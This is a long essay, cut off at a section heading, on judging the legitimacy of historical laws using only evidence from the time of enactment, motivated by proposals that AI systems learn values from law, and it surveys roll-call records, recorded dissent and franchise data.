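# Judging the legitimacy of historical laws by evidence from the time they were passed

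## Why past laws are scored only on what was known at the time

A law's legitimacy is its claim to people's acceptance, and much of that claim rests on how the law was passed, including who could vote for the legislature, how its members voted, whether the people affected could object, and how much time anyone had to consider it. Historians and courts have long asked such questions about old statutes. Some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now have reason to ask them too, because they propose that AI systems learn what people value partly by reading law.

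A law that a legislature passed in a panic, or while some of the people affected had no vote, is weaker evidence of what people valued than one it passed after open debate among representatives of everyone affected. A *discounting rule* is a stated procedure for giving a law less weight as evidence when there were defects in how it was passed. One way to test such a rule is to apply it to old laws that a later generation condemned. The test is fair only if the person scoring each law uses no facts from after the day it passed.

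### Law as evidence, and law as a command

In *Law Informs Code*, Nay (2023) proposes that AI systems learn from public law, because nobody can list in advance what a system ought to do in every situation it may meet. He describes public law as a knowledge base of democratically endorsed values attached to "state-action pairs", each combining a situation with something an agent might do in it. For example, a ban on using a phone while driving is evidence that legislators thought the combination seriously dangerous, and a ban on discrimination against gay and transgender employees is evidence of a prevailing attitude towards such discrimination.

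Nay adopts the legal scholar Richard McAdams's argument that a statute is evidence of public opinion, as well as of the views of the legislators who voted for it. Legislators who defy or misjudge public opinion risk losing their seats, so they study it. A statute therefore amounts to a summary of the polls they relied on, weighted by their expert sense of which polls to trust. Nay prefers this summary to the polls themselves because pollsters seldom cover local matters, keep to mainstream issues, and get answers that vary with the wording and the sample.

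McAdams's mechanism depends on legislators' fear of losing votes, so it makes law reflect the wishes of people who can vote. Legislators who burden a group without the legal right to vote lose nothing at the next election by misjudging that group's wishes. Nay concedes that law partly reflects historically contingent political power, and he calls methods for weighting laws by their "expressive power" an important open research area. He suggests that newer legislation might be a more current measure of attitudes, and that any estimate of expressive power should consider whether a law expresses the views of historically marginalised populations. Recency alone would not be enough, since a legislature can exclude people or rush a bill this year as easily as a century ago.

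Learning from law in this way differs from obeying it. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue for AI agents that serve their principals (the people or organisations they act for) loyally but refuse to break the law on their behalf. Law is a side constraint on such an agent, which has to know what the law forbids today but needs no view on what the prohibition reveals about anyone's values. Accordingly, the open questions on their research agenda include which laws the agent must follow, given that murder matters more than jaywalking, and how rigorously it must follow them, given that some disobedience is probably necessary for legal systems to evolve.

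O'Keefe and colleagues do rely on law as evidence when they explain why developers should prefer it to ethical principles of their own choosing. They argue that in a republic, law has the greatest legitimacy of any single "source or repository of values". They cite the design of the United States Constitution, under which a bill must pass separate bodies with different electorates and so, in their account, needs wide consensus. That is a factual claim about how statutes are passed, and it will be truer of some statutes than of others.

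The difference between treating a law as binding and treating it as evidence is clearest when the law has been repealed. Nobody has to obey it any longer, but it is still evidence of what an electorate, or its representatives, wanted when it was passed. Someone using a statute as evidence can also give it partial weight, whereas a judge has to decide whether it binds the defendant.

### What to do about unjust laws

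The widest account of the field is *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey by seventeen scholars of law, computer science and philosophy. It defines *legal alignment* as designing AI systems to operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. It describes three approaches: using the content of law as a target for the system's behaviour, using methods of legal interpretation to guide its reasoning, and copying legal structures such as the duties an agent owes a principal. The survey treats the content of law partly as evidence and partly as command. It presents legal rules as a source of "normative content", but the system it describes mostly complies with the rules that would apply to a human in its place. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues regard compliance as the minimum for good conduct, because law encodes only a small part of what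 a community values.

Kolt and colleagues base their case for law first on process. They argue that in democracies under the rule of law, legal rules come from institutions that people recognise as legitimate and that are, at least in principle, transparent and open to participation. One of their open questions is whether AI systems should give effect to unjust or oppressive laws. They note the old dispute over whether an unjust law is law at all, but decline to settle it. They are firm that a robustly aligned system will not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They leave other cases open, such as a tax law that harms most of the population although nobody has challenged its legality, and a tax law that falls mainly on a minority too weak politically to fight it through democratic channels.

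On the other side, the survey warns that an AI system that picks which laws to follow could make the law more ambiguous, undermine its equal application and, in time, erode the rule of law. Prosecutors who decide whom to charge and judges who review statutes raise the same problem, though the survey suggests that AI design adds new questions. One response it mentions is to align AI systems with universal human rights in international law, even where domestic law violates those rights.

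A discounting rule avoids part of this danger because it changes how much a system infers from a law about people's values, but not the system's duty to comply. Publishing the rule in advance also leaves the system less discretion than letting it judge case by case which laws are bad. However, a system that has learned to regard a statute as poor evidence of anyone's values might also come to treat it as a weak reason for action, so developers would have to check for that.

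Laws that now seem clearly wrong raise a harder problem. Readers today need no argument that a slavery statute is wrong, but much of that ease comes from later events, which the legislators who passed such statutes had not seen. A rule for discounting these laws must therefore rely on some sign of illegitimacy that was visible when they were passed.

Critics of the whole approach doubt that law can supply a sound standard even for judging laws. In an online debate over Nay's proposal, one objected that legal theories are tested inside the legal system, where unjust power distorts the tests, and gave disenfranchisement as an example. The critic argued that nobody can validate a law in a way that most people would accept, and that developers have only law as it exists to work with, not the idealised democratic kind. The reply was that courts validate laws in a way that is widely accepted, and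 that the real disagreement is over whether enactment by a democratic government makes a law legitimate. The reply is right in the sense that a court can settle whether a statute is in force and what it requires. But when a court upholds a statute against people who had no vote, its judgment does little to settle whether the statute reflects the values of the people it governs.

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, makes a related objection to O'Keefe and colleagues, that law is an unstable proxy for social values because laws can lag behind social change and embody the biases of dominant groups, and because legal systems conflict with one another. Nay's main answer to outdated law is that legislatures keep amending and repealing it, so a system that follows the statute book keeps up with society's latest preferences. Kolt and colleagues make the same argument. But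 revision comes late, and until a legislature repeals a bad law, a system that learns from the statute book gives it full weight. A discounting rule is an attempt to lower that weight sooner.

### Fair procedure and just content

A legislature can pass an unjust law through a faultless procedure, with all adults entitled to vote in elections, a long debate and a recorded majority, or a just law through a defective one. For example, the first law that gives a group the vote normally comes from a legislature that the group had no part in electing, so scoring laws only on who could vote would lower that law's score.

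Discounting rules look at the procedure by which a law was passed, because discounting laws for unjust content would be circular. A designer would already have to know which contents are unjust, when the point of consulting law was to learn about values without building in the designer's own. Hernandez Delgado finds the same circularity in law-following AI. A system that follows the spirit of the law as well as its letter has to work out the purpose behind each rule, which raises the contested problem of values again. Procedural facts partly avoid this problem. For example, people with opposed moral views can agree on whether the tenants of a district had the vote in 1890. Somebody still has to decide that disenfranchisement counts as a defect and how heavily to weigh it, so value judgements remain, but they are fewer and open to inspection.

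The discount therefore rests on the assumption that laws made through a defective process also tend to be unjust in what they do. McAdams's mechanism makes this plausible, since legislators who need not fear a group's votes can burden it at little political risk. The assumption could still be wrong, and old laws are the evidence available for testing it.

### The retrospective test

A *retrospective test* scores old laws on evidence from the time they passed and checks whether laws that people later condemned score lower than similar laws that nobody condemned. No published test of exactly this kind is known. Kolt and colleagues map out evaluations of AI systems rather than laws, covering whether the systems comply with law and how they reason about it. The design described here is a proposal and has no results yet.

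1. **Choose the laws.** The researcher assembles a set of *repudiated laws* and, for each, one or more *comparison laws* of similar date and kind that nobody repudiated. Without comparison laws, a rule that marked down every statute of the period would look like a success.
2. **Fix the cut-off date.** No information from after this date may enter a law's score. Normally it is the day of final passage or of assent, the formal approval by a head of state or governor that turns a bill into law.
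3. **Encode the evidence.** The researcher records the *enactment-time evidence*: facts about the law that existed, and could in principle have been recorded, by the cut-off date. A letter of protest from the week before the vote qualifies even if an archivist first opened it a century later. A historian's verdict on the vote does not, however well founded.
4. **Apply the discounting rule.** The rule, which its author has written down beforehand, turns the evidence into a *legitimacy score*, a number or set of numbers for how the law was made. A crude rule might start every law at 1, multiply by the share of affected adults who could vote, and halve the result if the bill passed within three days. A law that burdened people of whom 40 per cent had the vote, and that passed in two days, would score 0.2.
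5. **Compare the groups.** A convenient measure takes every possible pair of one repudiated and one comparison law and counts how often the repudiated law scores lower, with a tie counting as half. Ten laws of each sort make 100 pairs. If the repudiated law scores lower in 75 of them, ties in 10 and scores higher in 15, the result is 0.80. A rule with no power to tell the groups apart comes out near 0.50, and so does one that gives every law the same low mark.

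A high figure would show that the rule ranks laws in the right order, but not how many low-scoring laws are bad, because that also depends on how common repudiation is among all laws.

The choice of laws depends on whether a law was repudiated or only repealed. Kolt and colleagues observe that legislatures amend and repeal laws in response to changing social, economic or technological conditions. A city that scraps its licence fee for horse-drawn cabs does not blame the councillors who set it. A law counts as repudiated only if a later authority rejected it as wrong, by repealing it with an express condemnation, apologising for it or invalidating it. The reasons for an invalidation have to be checked, because a court that strikes down a statute because the wrong tier of government passed it has not called it unjust. Repeal and repudiation can also be decades apart, as when one generation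 quietly drops a law and another apologises for it.

Labeling laws by whether they later drew an apology can miss some unjust ones, because apologies tend to come when the injured group or its descendants have gained enough influence to obtain one. A law that wronged people who never gained that influence may be counted among the comparison laws. A good rule will give that law a low score, which will look like an error.

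### Why later reputation proves nothing

An invented case shows what can go wrong without a cut-off date. In 1890 a provincial legislature passes a Valley Act, which evicts the tenants of a river valley. In 1891 the same members pass a Harbour Act, which sets fees for shipowners. The province apologises for the Valley Act in 1985, while the Harbour Act is forgotten. A researcher who has read about the apology then rates how fairly each law was passed, from 0 to 10, and gives the Valley Act 2 and the Harbour Act 7. The repudiated law scores lower, as hoped, but the difference may come from the researcher's knowledge of the apology.

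Suppose, though, that the legislature's journals record the same things for both bills: one afternoon of debate, no petitions, and a voice vote, with no names or count. Suppose too that tenants and shipowners could vote on equal terms. Then nothing from 1890 or 1891 explains the five-point gap. The researcher based it on the 1985 apology, which is also why the Valley Act was classed as a repudiated law. The score and the label would therefore have agreed whether or not the rule was any good. This is an open form of *hindsight leakage*, in which later knowledge enters a score meant to exclude it.

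The two laws get the same score when judged only by the journals, so the rule fails to distinguish them, which its author would want to know. If the tenants had lacked the vote in 1890, the researcher could properly have given the Valley Act a lower score, because that fact existed when the Act passed.

The cut-off date applies only to the test. A system learning present-day values has good reason to consider the 1985 apology, and Nay suggests that AI could learn from the whole history of an area of law, from first drafts to later amendments. But a statute passed last month has no later amendments or apology, so a discounting rule can use only the circumstances of its passage.

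## Vote margins and dissent recorded in the legislature

A researcher who scores how a law passed normally looks first at the vote. If a bill passed by 51 votes to 49, nearly half the legislators objected, and a list of how each member voted may show which districts and parties the objectors represented. But legislatures keep such lists for only some laws, and the US Congress has done so for a small minority. Even where the figures survive, a large majority does not always mean that legislators agreed with the law, because its supporters may have shut opponents out of the chamber or frightened them into voting for it.

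### How a vote becomes a record

Most chambers begin with a voice vote. Members call out "aye" or "no", the presiding officer judges which side is louder, and the clerk records only whether the motion passed. *Laws and Roll Calls in the U.S. Congress, 1891–1994* (Clinton and Lapinski, 2008) explains that the House of Representatives then takes a division if the Speaker is unsure of the result or a member asks for one. Supporters and then opponents stand while an official counts them, and the journal gives the two totals. It lists members' names only after a roll call.

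The US Constitution lets one-fifth of the members present in either chamber demand a roll call, and it requires one whenever Congress votes on overriding a president's veto. In the modern House, 44 members (one-fifth of a quorum) are enough, and in the Senate as few as 11 are. A single representative can sometimes force a roll call in a sparsely attended House by objecting that too few members are present to do business. So if a law passed without a roll call, fewer than one-fifth of those present pressed for one. This is weak evidence that the law faced no large and determined opposition, since opponents may also prefer to keep their own votes off the record.

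The number of roll calls has changed with the rules. The Congressional Research Service, which does research for members of Congress, counts 103 record votes in the House in the Congress of 1929–30 and 1,218 in the Congress of 2003–04. Electronic voting arrived in the early 1970s, and before 1971 the House allowed no record votes in the Committee of the Whole, where it debates most amendments. A representative who tried to soften a bill there in 1924 may have lost by a single vote, with no record of how each member voted.

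In a British "division", members walk through separate lobbies while clerks take their names. The House of Commons has published official lists of those names since 1836 and the House of Lords since 1857. For earlier Commons divisions, the official journal normally gives only the totals and the names of the tellers who did the counting. A Commons division of 1840 therefore counts as a roll call in the sense used here, unlike an American division.

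*The European Parliament and Transnational Political Conflict* (Gabel and Carrubba, 2004) reports that in the European Parliament, a voice vote or show of hands records only the result, an electronic vote records the totals, and a roll call records each member's choice. *Considerations for Mexican Legislative Politics* (Panoramas, 2016) reports that Mexico's Congress called the roll but printed only the totals during the last decades of one-party rule. A coder can handle these differences by keeping separate fields for the result, the totals and the names. If a law passed on a voice vote, the number of noes is unknown, so the coder should leave it blank instead of entering zero.

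### Measuring the margin

Once the vote totals are known, a researcher can state the margin in several ways, and the choice can greatly change a law's score. Suppose a chamber has 100 seats and passes a bill by 48 votes to 12.

- **Share of votes cast** divides the ayes by the ayes and noes together. Here it is 48/60, or 80 per cent.
- **Share of all members** divides the ayes by the number of seats. Here it is 48 per cent, so the bill passed without the support of half the chamber.
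- **Absences** are the seats that cast no vote, here 40 per cent of the total.
- **Cross-party support** is the share of each party's voting members who voted aye. A simple summary takes the lowest share among parties above a certain size. If all 48 ayes came from one party and all 12 noes from the other, it is zero, despite the 80 per cent majority.

Absences need the most care. A missing member may be ill or travelling, or may have "paired" with a member on the other side so that both could stay away without affecting the result. Others stay away to avoid taking a position, or because they are in prison. Rosas, Shomer and Haptonstahl (2015), in *No News is News*, argue that analysts of roll calls often cannot treat missing votes as uninformative. A coder should therefore record the reason for an absence where a source from the time gives it, and otherwise mark the reason unknown.

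When a legislature has two chambers, it is safer to record both margins and score the law on the lower one, because averaging them would let a near-unanimous upper house offset a sharply divided lower house. The researcher also has to decide which vote to use, because a bill may go through a dozen votes before the final one, and members who fought it earlier may have given up by the end.

### Most US statutes have no recorded vote

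Most US statutes have no vote margin to measure. Clinton and Lapinski matched every public statute of 1891–1994, more than 35,000 in all, with every recorded vote in Congress. Even counting votes before final passage, about 86 per cent of the statutes had no recorded vote in either chamber. Only 11.9 per cent had one in the House, 7.9 per cent in the Senate, and 5.5 per cent in both.

In an extreme case, the Congress of 1929–31 enacted 1,009 public statutes, of which 14 had a recorded vote on final passage in the House and 15 in the Senate. Clinton and Lapinski found that, across the century, the correlation between the number of laws a Congress passed and the number that had a roll call was almost exactly zero.

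Trivial laws account for only part of the gap. Among the 3,500 most notable laws, roughly the top tenth, nearly 46 per cent had no House roll call of any kind. Among the top 500, the figure was nearly 24 per cent, or 118 laws. One of them was the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, or Wagner Act, which gave most private-sector workers a legal right to form unions and bargain collectively. Neither chamber recorded a vote on the White Slave Traffic Act of 1910, the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 or the 1970 act that created the passenger railway Amtrak.

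Clinton and Lapinski doubt that a missing roll call means nearly everyone agreed. In 1933 and 1934 the House called the roll on the Home Owners' Loan Act, which passed by 383 votes to 3, and on the Liquor Taxing Act, which passed by 388 to 5, but it recorded no vote on the Securities Act of 1933 or the National Housing Act of 1934. The House also recorded no vote on the Wagner Act, which worried southern members in particular. Clinton and Lapinski suggest several possible reasons, including that the Senate may already have made the necessary compromises or that members may have wanted to hide their votes, but they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

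They then used a statistical model of the 3,500 most notable laws to estimate the chance that both chambers held a roll call on final passage. For a law with typical characteristics, the chance was 17 per cent. It rose to 51 per cent for a law in the top 500, and higher still for one in the top 250. Laws on international affairs were about 12 percentage points more likely to have roll calls in both chambers than laws on domestic affairs. After the calendar reforms of the 1930s, laws passed in the session just before an election were about 4 points more likely to have them. Roll calls probably became more common after the reforms of the early 1970s, though that estimate was less certain.

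Over 98 per cent of laws that gave benefits to particular places or people, such as a bridge for one district, had no recorded vote. Clinton and Lapinski attribute this to electoral incentives. A member can easily claim credit for a local bridge and has little wish to defend every other member's bridge in public. Credit for a broad national law is harder to claim, so members want their position on record. Their model gives this explanation only modest support. It classifies 74 per cent of the notable laws correctly, compared with 70 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome.

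War had no detectable effect on the use of roll calls, although members might be expected to avoid them in wartime to appear united. The estimated effect was a fall of less than one percentage point, but a fall of 8 points or a rise of 6 would also fit the data. The measure covers the Spanish-American War, the two world wars and Korea. Clinton and Lapinski left out Vietnam because including it changed the estimate dramatically, which they attributed to the many institutional changes of those years. Some wartime laws did pass without a record of how each member voted, including the act of March 1942 that made it a crime to defy the military orders used to remove Japanese Americans from the West Coast.

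The coding scheme Clinton and Lapinski use has a category called "sovereignty", which includes immigration, civil rights and Native American affairs. Later generations have condemned many old laws on these subjects. About 94 per cent of the roughly 6,800 statutes in the category had no recorded vote of any kind, compared with 77 per cent of those on domestic affairs. The gap is narrower among notable laws, but sovereignty laws were still 11 percentage points less likely to have a recorded vote in the Senate. A discounting rule that required a vote count would therefore be unusable most often on the laws it was meant to identify.

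A researcher could test the rule only on famous laws, which have more roll calls, but fame depends partly on later events. The ranking of notable laws comes from an earlier article by the same two political scientists, Clinton and Lapinski. *Measuring Legislative Accomplishment, 1877–1994* combines 19 sets of ratings. Six relied mainly on assessments from around the time each law passed, such as newspaper coverage, and the other 13 drew on later histories and surveys of landmark legislation. A law can therefore rank high because historians found its consequences important, even though no legislator could have known them when it passed. Using the ranking to pick laws would not put later knowledge directly into any score, but later knowledge would affect which laws were used to test the rule. Ratings from the time would avoid this, but they would favour laws that attracted a lot of newspaper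 attention.

### Selective recording in other parliaments

The American pattern is not unusual. *Roll-Call Vote Selection* (Ainsley, Carrubba and colleagues, 2020) examined the voting rules of 145 legislative chambers in 105 countries. In 105 of the chambers, or 72 per cent, the standard method for most business leaves no public record of individual votes. Only 18 chambers vote exclusively by roll call. Roll calls can be rare even where they are easy to demand. In Barbados a single member can require one, yet only 3 of the lower house's 2,080 votes between 2014 and 2019 were roll calls.

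Written rules can also mislead. In *Selection Effects in Roll Call Votes*, Hug (2006) counted 20 countries out of 92 whose parliaments publish every vote, and 23 whose parliaments publish none. He placed the United States among the 20, but two years later Clinton and Lapinski showed that few of its laws had any recorded vote.

The European Parliament offers good evidence that parliaments do not choose at random which votes to record, so researchers cannot assume that the recorded ones are a fair sample. In *A Second Look at Legislative Behavior in the European Parliament*, Carrubba, Gabel and colleagues (2004) report that more than three-quarters of its votes in most years were not by roll call. Party groups, which are alliances of national parties, requested most of the roll calls, and the paper describes two motives. A group's leaders may want to see whether their own members obey, so that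 they can identify and punish rebels. They may also want to advertise their position to voters or embarrass a rival group by exposing its divisions.

In *Off the Record*, Carrubba, Gabel and colleagues (2006) compared roll-call votes with all votes taken in the 1999–2000 parliamentary year. Bills and reports from a handful of committees accounted for over two-thirds of the roll calls but less than a third of all votes. Resolutions with no legislative effect made up more than three-quarters of the roll calls but under half of all votes. Some groups, most of all the Greens, requested far more roll calls than expected for their size.

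To study how members vote when their names are not published, Hug obtained individual voting records from the Swiss lower house. An electronic system had recorded every vote there since 1994, but parliament automatically published only final votes and votes on urgent measures. Thirty members could demand publication of any other vote. Hug had access to all 6,052 votes from 1995 to 2003, including 3,939 that parliament had not published.

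The Rice index measures party unity as the difference between a party's ayes and noes, divided by their sum. A party that splits 80 to 20 scores 0.6, and a unanimous one scores 1. In 1995–99 the Christian Democrats averaged 0.98 on automatically published votes, 0.76 on unpublished votes and 0.71 on votes that members had asked to publish. The Radicals, a centre-right party, were also most united on the automatically published votes and least united on the requested ones. In the following term, unity was about the same on requested and unpublished votes, but both parties were still far more united on the automatically published ones.

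Hug's explanation is that most conflicts are over by the final vote, though he accepts that party leaders may also press their members harder at that stage. Either way, a researcher who looks only at the final vote will find less dissent than the bill aroused. A field for the closest recorded vote at any stage, such as a motion to send the bill back to committee, is worth adding. Hug's counts also correct the later survey by Ainsley and colleagues, which gives the Swiss house a roll-call share of 66 per cent. That appears to be the share left unpublished. The published share was 35 per cent, which lowers the survey's average for 15 chambers from 12 per cent to about 10.

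*Is there a selection bias in roll call votes?* (Hix, Noury and Roland, 2018) gives some evidence that strategic requests for roll calls did not distort measures of party unity in the European Parliament. In 2009 the Parliament made roll calls compulsory on final legislative votes, while groups still had to request them on amendments. If strategic requests had distorted the earlier figures, unity on final votes should have changed differently from unity on amendments after 2009. On a scale from 0 to 1, average unity rose from 0.78 to 0.79 on final votes and from 0.76 to 0.79 on amendments, and the difference between the two changes was not statistically significant.

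This is good evidence that requested and compulsory roll calls give a similar picture of party unity in that parliament. But it compares only recorded votes, and Hix and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how members vote when their names aren't recorded. A discounting rule also needs evidence about margins rather than party unity, since every party could be perfectly united on both recorded and unrecorded votes while the recorded ones were much closer. Clinton and Lapinski make a similar point with an imaginary Congress that passes one bill on a party-line roll call and a thousand others unanimously by voice vote. Anyone who studied only its roll calls would think it was deeply divided.

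### What a large majority can mean

A narrow vote is fairly easy to interpret, since many legislators openly opposed the law. A lopsided vote may reflect consensus, but it may also have occurred because the people who would have objected had no representatives in the chamber, or because members were coerced.

A vote count has to be read together with who could vote, because laws aimed at people without a vote have passed by both wide and narrow margins. The 383 to 3 vote for the Home Owners' Loan Act, which helped families refinance their mortgages during the Depression, looks like consensus. The Chinese Exclusion Act of 1882, which barred Chinese labourers from entering the country, also passed the House easily, by more than five to one. Chinese immigrants could not become citizens, so they could not vote, and no representative depended on their support. Congress has since expressed regret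 for the act, but it would have rated well under a rule that rewarded large majorities. The Indian Removal Act of 1830, whose targets were also almost entirely without a vote, passed the House by only about five votes out of some 200.

Germany's Enabling Act of 23 March 1933 shows how coercion can appear in recorded votes. The act allowed Hitler's government to make laws without parliament, including laws that departed from the constitution, so it needed the majority required for a constitutional amendment. Two-thirds of the members of the Reichstag, the elected chamber, had to be present, and two-thirds of those present had to vote in favour.

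| Party | Seats | For | Against | No vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Socialists | 288 | 288 | 0 | 0 |
| Social Democrats | 120 | 0 | 94 | 26 |
| Communists | 81 | 0 | 0 | 81 |
| Centre Party | 73 | 72 | 0 | 1 |
| German Nationalists | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Bavarian People's Party | 19 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Smaller parties | 14 | 13 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **647** | **444** | **94** | **109** |

The act won 82.5 per cent of the votes cast, equal to 68.6 per cent of all seats. (Some histories give 441 votes in favour.) Its cross-party support also looks broad, since every party that voted, except the Social Democrats, backed it without a vote against. A coder who saw only the votes for and against would class it as one of the more widely supported laws of the period.

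The absences are the first reason to be cautious about the margin. All 81 Communist deputies were under arrest, in hiding or abroad. Of the 26 missing Social Democrats, some were in custody, some had fled and some were ill. The obvious correction is to count all 107 as votes against. The act then has 444 votes out of 645, or 68.8 per cent, which is still more than two-thirds, so on paper the arrests did not decide the result.

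The Centre Party's 72 votes decided whether the Enabling Act of 1933 passed. If its deputies had voted no, and the missing deputies of the left had been there to do the same, support would have fallen to 372 out of 645, or 58 per cent, short of the two-thirds the act needed. The Centre's deputies voted in a hall full of uniformed Nazi stormtroopers, after Hitler had promised to respect the churches and the courts. A minority of them, including the former chancellor Heinrich Brüning, had opposed the bill in a private meeting beforehand but then voted for it with the rest of the party. No formula based on the vote totals can determine how the party would have voted if its deputies had been safe.

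A mild adjustment for absences does not help much either. One such rule could multiply the share of all members who voted for a law by the share who were free to attend. If all 107 missing deputies of the left are counted as not free, the Enabling Act scores 0.686 × 0.835, or 0.57. A law that passed 51 to 49 in a free chamber with full attendance scores lower, at 0.51. It would be better to treat the detention of members, or armed men in the chamber, as a separate defect that cancels any credit for the margin.

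A coder can record the evidence for such a defect without using anything that happened after 23 March 1933. The party totals and the presence of the stormtroopers were public. Otto Wels, who spoke against the act for the Social Democrats, referred openly to the persecution of his party. On the same day, the Reichstag changed its rules so that its president could count deputies who were absent without an accepted excuse as present, which guarded against a boycott.

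A more general proposal is to let the share of votes in favor raise a law's score only if members could attend and vote freely and the people affected had some say in electing them. Otherwise, a large majority may only be the result of exclusion or threats.

### Dissent outside the vote

Legislators had other ways to object, some of which left a record of their reasons as well as their names. These records are useful where a law passed on a voice vote, or where opponents gave up before the final vote. Each method was open only to certain people in certain legislatures, so a coder needs three values for each one: *used*, *available but not used*, and *not available*. Without the third value, a legislature that gave its members no way to protest would seem to have had less dissent than one that did.

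A peer who had voted against a motion in the House of Lords could enter a signed protest in the House's official journal, with or without reasons, and other dissenting peers could add their names. The journals survive, and in 1875 the economist James Thorold Rogers published the protests in three volumes. The protests are especially valuable for votes before 1857, because the Lords published no lists of how peers had voted before that year.

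In 1774, for example, eleven peers protested against the Massachusetts Government Act, which rewrote the colony's charter. They objected, among other things, that Parliament had not proved any offence that would forfeit the charter, and had not given the colonists notice or heard their defence. A discounting rule depends on identifying procedural defects like these, and here participants in the proceedings identified them at the time.

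The coder can record how many peers signed, what share of the opposing votes they made up, and whether each reason concerned the law's content or how the House had handled it. The House sometimes ordered its clerks to strike protests out of the journal, so peers may have protested even where the journal shows nothing. Peers sat by inheritance or appointment, so the number of signatures measures opposition only within a small elite.

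**Minority reports from committees.** Members who disagree with their committee's verdict on a bill can write down their objections. In Congress, these "minority views" usually appear in the same document as the committee's report, and most are preserved in the US Congressional Serial Set, a bound series of official documents that began in 1817. Since 1970, committee members have had a right to time to prepare these views. Before then, they depended more on custom and the majority's goodwill. Select committees of the British House of Commons issue no separate minority report, but a dissenting member can propose an alternative draft, which the committee publishes in its minutes.

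A coder can record how many committee members signed a minority report, their share of the committee, their parties and their reasons for dissenting. Committee members have often studied a bill more closely than anyone else in the chamber, so a minority report can show which harms legislators had been warned about. But party leaders usually decide who sits on a committee, and an opponent without a seat cannot sign. If the bill skipped the committee stage, the right code is *not available*.

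Only the head of the executive can write a veto message. A US president who returns a bill must send Congress his objections, and the chamber that receives them must enter them in its journal. Published collections of presidential papers also reprint them. State governors have similar powers, and their messages are usually in the journals of the state legislature. No British monarch has refused assent to a bill since 1708, so later British laws are always coded *not available*.

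Veto messages are useful when Congress passed the law over the president's objections or revised the bill after the veto. A bill that stays vetoed never becomes law, so the test does not apply to it. President Chester Arthur vetoed the first version of the Chinese Exclusion Act in April 1882, objecting that its twenty-year ban was unreasonable and broke the spirit of a recent treaty with China. Congress cut the ban to ten years, and Arthur signed the new bill in May. The coder should link the message to the later law, note each objection and record whether Congress met it. Here, Congress met the objection to the ban's length but kept the ban. When Congress overrides a veto, the coder also has a roll call to use, because the Constitution requires one.

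Any member whom the presiding officer calls can speak, so speeches are the most widely available form of dissent, and often the only one for a law passed on a voice vote. In the 1882 Senate debate on Chinese exclusion, George Hoar of Massachusetts argued that excluding people by race betrayed the Declaration of Independence. His speech shows that the main moral objection to the act was raised before it passed, not only in hindsight.

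A coder can count the members who spoke against a bill and sort their arguments. Complaints of haste, missing information or a failure to hear the people affected should have a separate code, because they bear directly on how the law was made. The coder should check these complaints against other sources, since opponents have reason to exaggerate. Counting words or pages is less sensible, because one member may talk for a whole day to delay a vote, and limits on debate keep speeches short however strongly members feel.

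Incomplete reports of early debates limit all such counts. Until the 1770s the House of Commons treated reporting of its debates as a breach of its privileges, and journalists worked from memory and secondhand accounts. William Cobbett began a regular series in 1803, later known as Hansard after its printer, but for most of the century its editors compiled the text largely from newspapers. They often shortened speeches and put them into the third person, especially those of less prominent members. Hansard did not become a full, nearly word-for-word official report until 1909. Few Commons papers survive from before 1834, when a fire destroyed most of them.

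The records of Congress have similar gaps. The Senate met behind closed doors until the mid-1790s. The *Annals of Congress*, the usual source for debates before 1824, was compiled between 1834 and 1856 from newspapers and other records. The *Congressional Globe*, which began in 1833, printed summaries at first and fuller reports from around mid-century. The *Congressional Record* replaced it in 1873, and members have been able to revise their remarks there and insert speeches they never gave.

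An opponent may have spoken against a bill even if such a report contains no speech against it, because a reporter or editor may have thought the speech not worth the space. The coder should note the type of report beside each count and compare laws only when their reports are of the same type. For laws in the *Annals*, the original newspaper is also worth checking, because its reporter wrote within days of the debate, while the editors of the *Annals* chose what to keep after they had seen how some of these laws turned out.

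## Who could vote when the law was passed

Votes, protests and speeches in a legislature come only from its members. Whether those members represented anyone else depends partly on who could vote in the election that chose them. The usual measure is the *enfranchised share*, the proportion of a stated population with the legal right to vote. The share varies greatly with the population used, so researchers have to state which one they mean. After the Reform Act of 1832, for example, the voters of England and Wales made up about 18 per cent of adult men, 9 per cent of adults, and less than 5 per cent of the whole population.

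### Building the figure

The share of people who could vote depends on who is counted. Voters can be everyone the law entitled to vote or only those on the electoral register. They can be counted as a share of adult citizens, adult residents or everyone, including children. Suppose a territory has 1,000 people, of whom 500 are adults: 200 male citizens, 200 female citizens and 100 foreign labourers. All the male citizens may vote, but only 150 have registered. Entitled voters are then 50% of adult citizens, while registered voters are 15% of everyone.

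| Numerator | Share of adult citizens | Share of adult residents | Share of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 entitled | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 150 registered | 37.5% | 30% | 15% |

Adult residents are usually the best denominator for a discounting rule. The share of citizens who could vote leaves out people barred from citizenship, such as Chinese immigrants in the United States in 1882. The share of the whole population who could vote makes a country with many children look more restrictive than it was.

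*How many people could vote in the UK after the 1832 Reform* (Spychal, 2026) explains that electoral registers can list too many people as well as too few. It uses a dataset covering every constituency in the United Kingdom between the first two Reform Acts. At the 1847 election, at most 16.6 per cent of adult men were on the register. Men with property in several constituencies could vote in each, and people at the time estimated that they made up about 10 per cent of the register, so Spychal thinks the true share was closer to 15 per cent. In Ireland and Scotland, officials found it almost impossible to remove dead voters from the register. In England and Wales, a one-shilling annual fee and unreliable parish officials kept some qualified men off it.

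The share of men who could vote also varied widely from place to place. In 1847 the maximum was 20.8 per cent in England and 7.5 per cent in Ireland. It was one man in 50 in County Mayo and 58 per cent in the English borough of Beverley, though Spychal attaches a margin of 30 per cent to the Beverley figure. Shares differed even under the same rule. Men who occupied a house worth £10 a year in rent could vote in any borough, but they made up 9 per cent of men in Stoke and 25 per cent in Lambeth, where rents were higher. A coder therefore needs data on property as well as the legal rule to work out the share.

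A coder needs to know who could vote at the election that chose the legislators, which may have been years before they passed the law. British voters elected a House of Commons in December 1910 that sat until late 1918, and in February 1918 it gave the vote to most women over 30. No woman had voted for any of its members, so a coder who looked up the franchise for 1918 would wrongly count women among the voters who had elected the House that passed that year's laws.

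### What the historical datasets record

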